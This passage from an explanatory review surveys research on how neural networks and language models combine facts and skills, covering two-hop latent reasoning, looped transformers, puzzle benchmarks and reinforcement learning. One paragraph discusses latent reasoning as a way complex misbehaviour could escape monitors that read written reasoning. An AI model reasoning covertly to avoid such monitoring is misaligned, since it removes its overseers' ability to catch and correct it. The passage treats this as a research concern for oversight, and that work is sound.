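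These results show that such tasks do not require the sudden change. Induction heads may still play a part, because one head in the altered model still matched repeated patterns strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary one. Other heads may matter more. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy whole words by meaning and support tasks such as translation.

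### Interfering with syntax

In one study of grammar, an internal change also came just before a new ability. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) followed the training of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, some of BERT's attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Its score on the BLiMP grammar benchmark started to rise sharply soon afterwards.

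The attention pattern appeared before the grammatical ability, which suggests that the pattern made the ability possible but doesn't prove it. Among 25 copies of BERT trained with different random seeds, those with more of this attention pattern were not generally more capable.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the pattern during training. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

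| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the pattern throughout training removed the sudden rise in grammatical accuracy and left accuracy seven points lower. The penalised models still scored 17 points above chance, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. They acknowledge that the models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the pattern did not help, and it made the model worse at predicting words.

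The early penalty gave a small advantage that faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the penalty let the model learn other useful strategies before the attention pattern took over. When they kept the penalty on too long, the pattern never appeared in its usual sudden form, even after they removed the penalty.

The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically related words often help predict each other because of their meaning, as "builds" helps predict "nests", and the penalised models were worse at filling in hidden words generally. Penalising attention between equally informative but grammatically unrelated words would help separate the two effects, much as ignoring random tokens did in the copying experiment.

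## Testing finished language models for composition

Researchers can rarely check all of a finished language model's training data, so a correct answer may be memorised. The simplest tests of composition use two-step questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To work out the answer without writing intermediate steps, a model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, internally, which is called latent reasoning. Researchers usually also test each fact separately, to find out whether the model failed to combine the facts or lacked one of them.

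### Passing without combining anything

A model can answer the question about "Imagine" without identifying Lennon if its training text mentions the song and Yoko Ono together often enough for the model to associate them directly. It can also guess some answers from a name. For example, it could say that Italian is the language of the country where Giuseppe Verdi was born just because his name looks Italian.

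In 2024, researchers built a test to exclude both shortcuts. They dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that were easy to guess. They counted only cases in which a model could recall both facts. The best models combined the facts more than 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

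A procedure that could combine any two facts would not depend so heavily on the kind of bridge. The gap fits the behaviour of small networks, which could use a fact as the second step only if training had made it available for that step. Ordinary text often names a country and then gives a fact about it, but probably does this less often with a particular year.

### Teaching models invented facts

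Testing models on invented facts rules out memorised answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on all the separate facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-step question combining both facts, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 pairs.

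All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the new questions when they could write "Hay" before naming the city. When they had to answer immediately, they performed at chance. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city from another question.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that small networks had failed at the second step because their upper layers lacked a usable copy of the second fact. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this in Llama by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. The model still failed, which is evidence that the order of storage is not the only problem, though training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts. They then added a training signal that pushed Llama to represent the bridge entity partway through its layers. Llama learned to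 do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The training data may have contained too few two-step facts to teach these models to combine facts. It had at most 0.5 two-step facts per separate fact, compared with 5.4 to 18 in the work of Wang and colleagues, whose small networks learned to chain facts. Those networks also trained for far longer.

Llama did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. The first result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can directly link Russ and Showing if one document mentions both. When the facts are in the prompt, the model has to combine them but not recall them.

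The best evidence for latent reasoning in this study comes from pairs of facts in which only one was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked when that person's favourite language was released or who created it. Llama could not have memorised the answers, because the people were invented. Across 63 kinds of question, it answered about 20 per cent correctly without written steps. It knew over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, so it succeeded in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both.

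Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising, since Llama had failed completely when both facts were new. A result from small networks may explain it. Those networks could use an isolated fact only as the first step of a chain, and here the new fact always came first. Llama had met the second fact, about Scala, in many contexts during pretraining. If this explanation is right, Llama should fail again when an old fact comes first and a new one second, an order the experiment did not test.

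Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained models the size of GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, while the rest appeared only in separate facts. The researchers varied whether the combined text named the person in the middle, and whether it used ordinary sentences or structured records. After fine-tuning, accuracy on two-step questions was:

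| Combined text in pretraining | People who appeared in it | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the middle person out | 54% | 1% |
| Records that leave the middle person out | 71% | 1% |
| All four kinds of text | 76% | 1% |

Without combined text, the models answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts correctly, so they had the knowledge they needed. Text that named the middle person did not help by itself. Similarly, Detkov and Thomson's networks inferred missing transitions only when the middle state was hidden.

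The 76 per cent may overstate how much the models combined facts. The extra text could have stated the tested answers in other words, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1 per cent even for people who appeared in that text. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable procedure. They also conclude that a model must be given combined text about a person before it can combine facts about them. That is too strong as a general rule, because Llama answered questions about Nadia after being given only one separate fact about her. In Karmim and colleagues' test, however, both facts were about people who never appeared in combined text, so the second step should fail too.

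Language models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for one of these other people's birth years. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that, and changing their design or the prompt's wording did not make them reliable. Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, managed a similar task in tests by Balesni and colleagues, but it had trained on far more text. The failure is therefore better evidence of too little training than of a limit on what a network of that size can learn.

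### Longer chains in recent models

Much larger models have improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from around the start of 2026, Greenblatt tested them on chains of real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts to make memorised answers unlikely, and gave each type of question many possible answers so that always choosing the most common one would score under 5 per cent. Greenblatt did not count questions such as "When was the 17th US president born?" as two-step, because "17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson.

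| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Many of the chains used a number as a bridge, and the best models of 2024 had almost always failed on bridges of that kind. The two tests used different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the change is too large for that difference alone to explain.

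The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler is unrelated to the problem, but the model processes each extra token and can apparently use that computation. Without it, Gemini scored 46 per cent on two-step problems and 18 per cent on three-step problems. The term "latent" is slightly awkward here because the model gets extra computation, even though it writes no reasoning.

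Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the answer for the model and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, but the unusual prompt may also have made its answers worse.

Adding up several facts was easier for the models than following a chain of the same length. A model can look up all the facts in a sum at once, whereas each lookup in a chain needs the result of the one before. Recalling the facts is also a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put complete lookup tables in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three steps perfectly and got over 75 per cent of four-step chains right. This is far better than the result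 in *Physics of Language Models*, although copying from a table is a simpler task.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended the range again in September 2026. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most informative group of questions differs only in the starting point. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where a city's airport bears the inventor's name. The city is Belgrade throughout, but the model has to do more to find it each time:

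| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Most models know that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the drop from 62 to 20 per cent probably comes from the extra step rather than a missing fact. A model could also skip the first steps, since few airports are named after inventors. Astra cannot have relied on that shortcut alone, because its accuracy fell as the questions grew longer. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three, but describes the prompts as informal, and 24 prompts are too few to establish a precise limit.

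Part of the improvement may come from Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, like the small networks that learned to combine isolated facts. Subramani suggests that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. A token seems to pass through less than twice as many layers in Astra as in GPT-4, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

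OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence. Subramani finds this explanation uninformative because something specific must allow the extra steps. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that a larger model also does more hidden computation before each token. Astra and Sol are different models with different training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of looping. Isolating it would require two versions of one model that differ only in whether they loop.

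These results also matter for oversight, because people can read a model's written reasoning but not its latent reasoning. Balesni and colleagues studied two-step questions for that reason. If models could not combine two facts without writing out the steps, complicated misbehaviour would probably require written reasoning that a monitor could catch. The newer scores weaken that argument, although four or five lookups are still far from a complex plan. Several safety experts told Fortune that other companies might now copy the looped design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

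The frontier results do not overturn Balesni and colleagues' finding about newly taught facts, because Greenblatt and Subramani both used facts the models had learned in pretraining, where a fact about an element or a city appears in many settings. These results do not show whether Astra could combine two facts it had learned only in separate documents, though small experiments with looped networks suggest that it might.

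### Long problems and the charge of pattern matching

*Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, makes the best-known case for pattern matching. It tested models on problems with many more steps, including multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent. After fine-tuning on many multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones.

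A system that follows the right rule but sometimes slips will also do worse on longer problems. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine products of single digits, and two four-digit numbers take 16. If GPT-4 had been equally reliable on every step, 59 per cent on the shorter problems would imply about 39 per cent on the longer ones. It actually scored 4 per cent, so the steps must have become less reliable as the numbers got longer. That is consistent with pattern matching, but also with a model reaching the limit of its capacity for latent computation.

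These scores don't show what models can do now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested and a "meaningful step change", partly because of how well it solves environments new to it. This counts against the stronger prediction that language models would solve only problems much like their training examples, though it doesn't settle how Astra works.

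The argument resumed in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write long reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure helped little, which the researchers took as a sign that the models could not reliably carry out an explicit rule.

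Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Apple researchers had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. Even at ten tokens a move, the full list would be over 300,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed to produce. Models could write a short program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for one. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

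The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about output length explains less, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten discs, where the list of 1,023 moves would fit within the limit. A later reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, let models solve the tower in stages and found that they still struggled at around eight discs. However, models handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs.

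Occasional slips could account for much of the remaining collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without an error only 36 per cent of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. A sudden collapse therefore shows that a model cannot apply the rule as reliably as a simple program can, but the model may still have learned the rule. People who do the puzzle by hand are also less reliable than a program.

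Newer systems often leave the repetitive part of a task to a program. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied this in harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. In the kind they prefer, the model handles a long document by writing code rather than reading it directly. The code cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. They trained models with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. For the largest increase in length, training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and test documents had up to 4 million.

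With the harness, scores on the long tasks rose almost in step with scores on the short ones. The model alone often learned the short tasks faster but improved much less on the long ones. When code could do the whole task, a harness without extra copies of the model also did well. The copies were needed for tasks such as sorting thousands of questions by topic, which takes judgement at each step.

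Each copy receives only a short piece of a familiar kind, so the network itself never has to process an input of unfamiliar length. The system as a whole generalises to new combinations, with an ordinary program doing part of the combining. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly have cited such a system in support of their view, since its general rule is a piece of symbolic code, although the model wrote that code and learned through training what to write.

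### Learning to combine skills by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, its answers are checked, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RL has become a standard part of training reasoning models. Because it can only reward what a model already sometimes produces, some researchers suspect that it only strengthens existing abilities. Experimenters can test this using tasks that combine simpler ones, because they can train a model on the simpler tasks with or without the combination.

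In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built tasks from operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step task might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0. A combined task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on single steps and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both copies were trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested on problems of size up to 30.

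Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. The difference between the two kinds of training was small when a task repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions and deletions, and largest when separate branches of a computation had to be combined at the end. On those branching tasks, the copy trained on single steps was almost perfect at the individual steps, but its performance on the full task soon fell to nearly zero. Two other models showed the same asymmetry on tasks with mixed operations.

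One reason is that errors accumulate. Another is that a chain of operations produces intermediate states that may never have appeared in training on single operations. The comparison also favours combined training because each combined problem contains several operations, so the same number of training steps gives more practice. That cannot explain the results on the branching tasks, though, because there the copy trained on single operations had little left to learn about those operations.

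*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored over 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. The exceptions involved closely related skills.

Practice on short combinations does help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to the first is needed for the second. The test used chains of three. Compared with RL on the original single problems, the accuracy was:

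| Model size (weights) | RL on single problems | RL on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These gains are large, but every model could already solve many three-part chains without practice on pairs. The result is therefore good evidence that RL extends an existing ability to compose, but not that it creates one.

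Two studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning (RL) can teach language models to combine skills if they cannot already do so. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught models separate functions that transform strings of letters, and found that RL could then teach them to apply one function to the result of another. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a contrary result with chains of algebra problems. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first imitated some two-part worked examples. Without those examples, the same RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

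The difficulty of the first combined problems may explain the disagreement, though this is a guess because neither study tested it directly. A model that gets each part right half the time and always carries results forward correctly will solve a five-part chain about 3 per cent of the time, enough for RL to have some correct answers to reward. A model that never carries a result forward will get no reward, however well it knows the parts. Two-part examples would remove that obstacle, as would a task easy enough for the model to combine two steps by chance.

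RL can also lead models to combine skills in new structures. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They sorted the solutions by structure. For example, (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) has two halves of equal size, while 7 − (5 − (2 × 3)) nests each step inside the right-hand side of the one before. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used structures absent from training. They learned the balanced structures first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number of such an expression before writing the rest.

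On present evidence, RL rarely turns separately trained skills into a combined one. It does teach models to handle combinations that are longer than the ones they practised, and sometimes structured differently, so "sharpening" is too weak a word for it. In nearly all of this work, the models write out their intermediate results, so the gains are in written reasoning and provide little evidence about whether a model can combine facts without writing out the steps.

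### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures and settled other long-open problems, and proof-checking software confirmed every step of some of these arguments. The systems cannot have copied the proofs, because no training text contained them. A long proof also has to combine known results in a new way, and the checker would reject it for a single bad step. This is the clearest evidence that systems built on language models can produce new and correct combinations of known parts. It is not evidence of latent composition, because the systems could write down as many intermediate steps as they needed and check their work. We also cannot tell from a finished proof whether the network applied general rules or a vast stock of familiar moves, because either could produce the same text. Conversely, wrong answers do not show that a model lacks the relevant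 information. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) could read information about combined meanings from the internal states of small, older models that often failed to use it in their answers.
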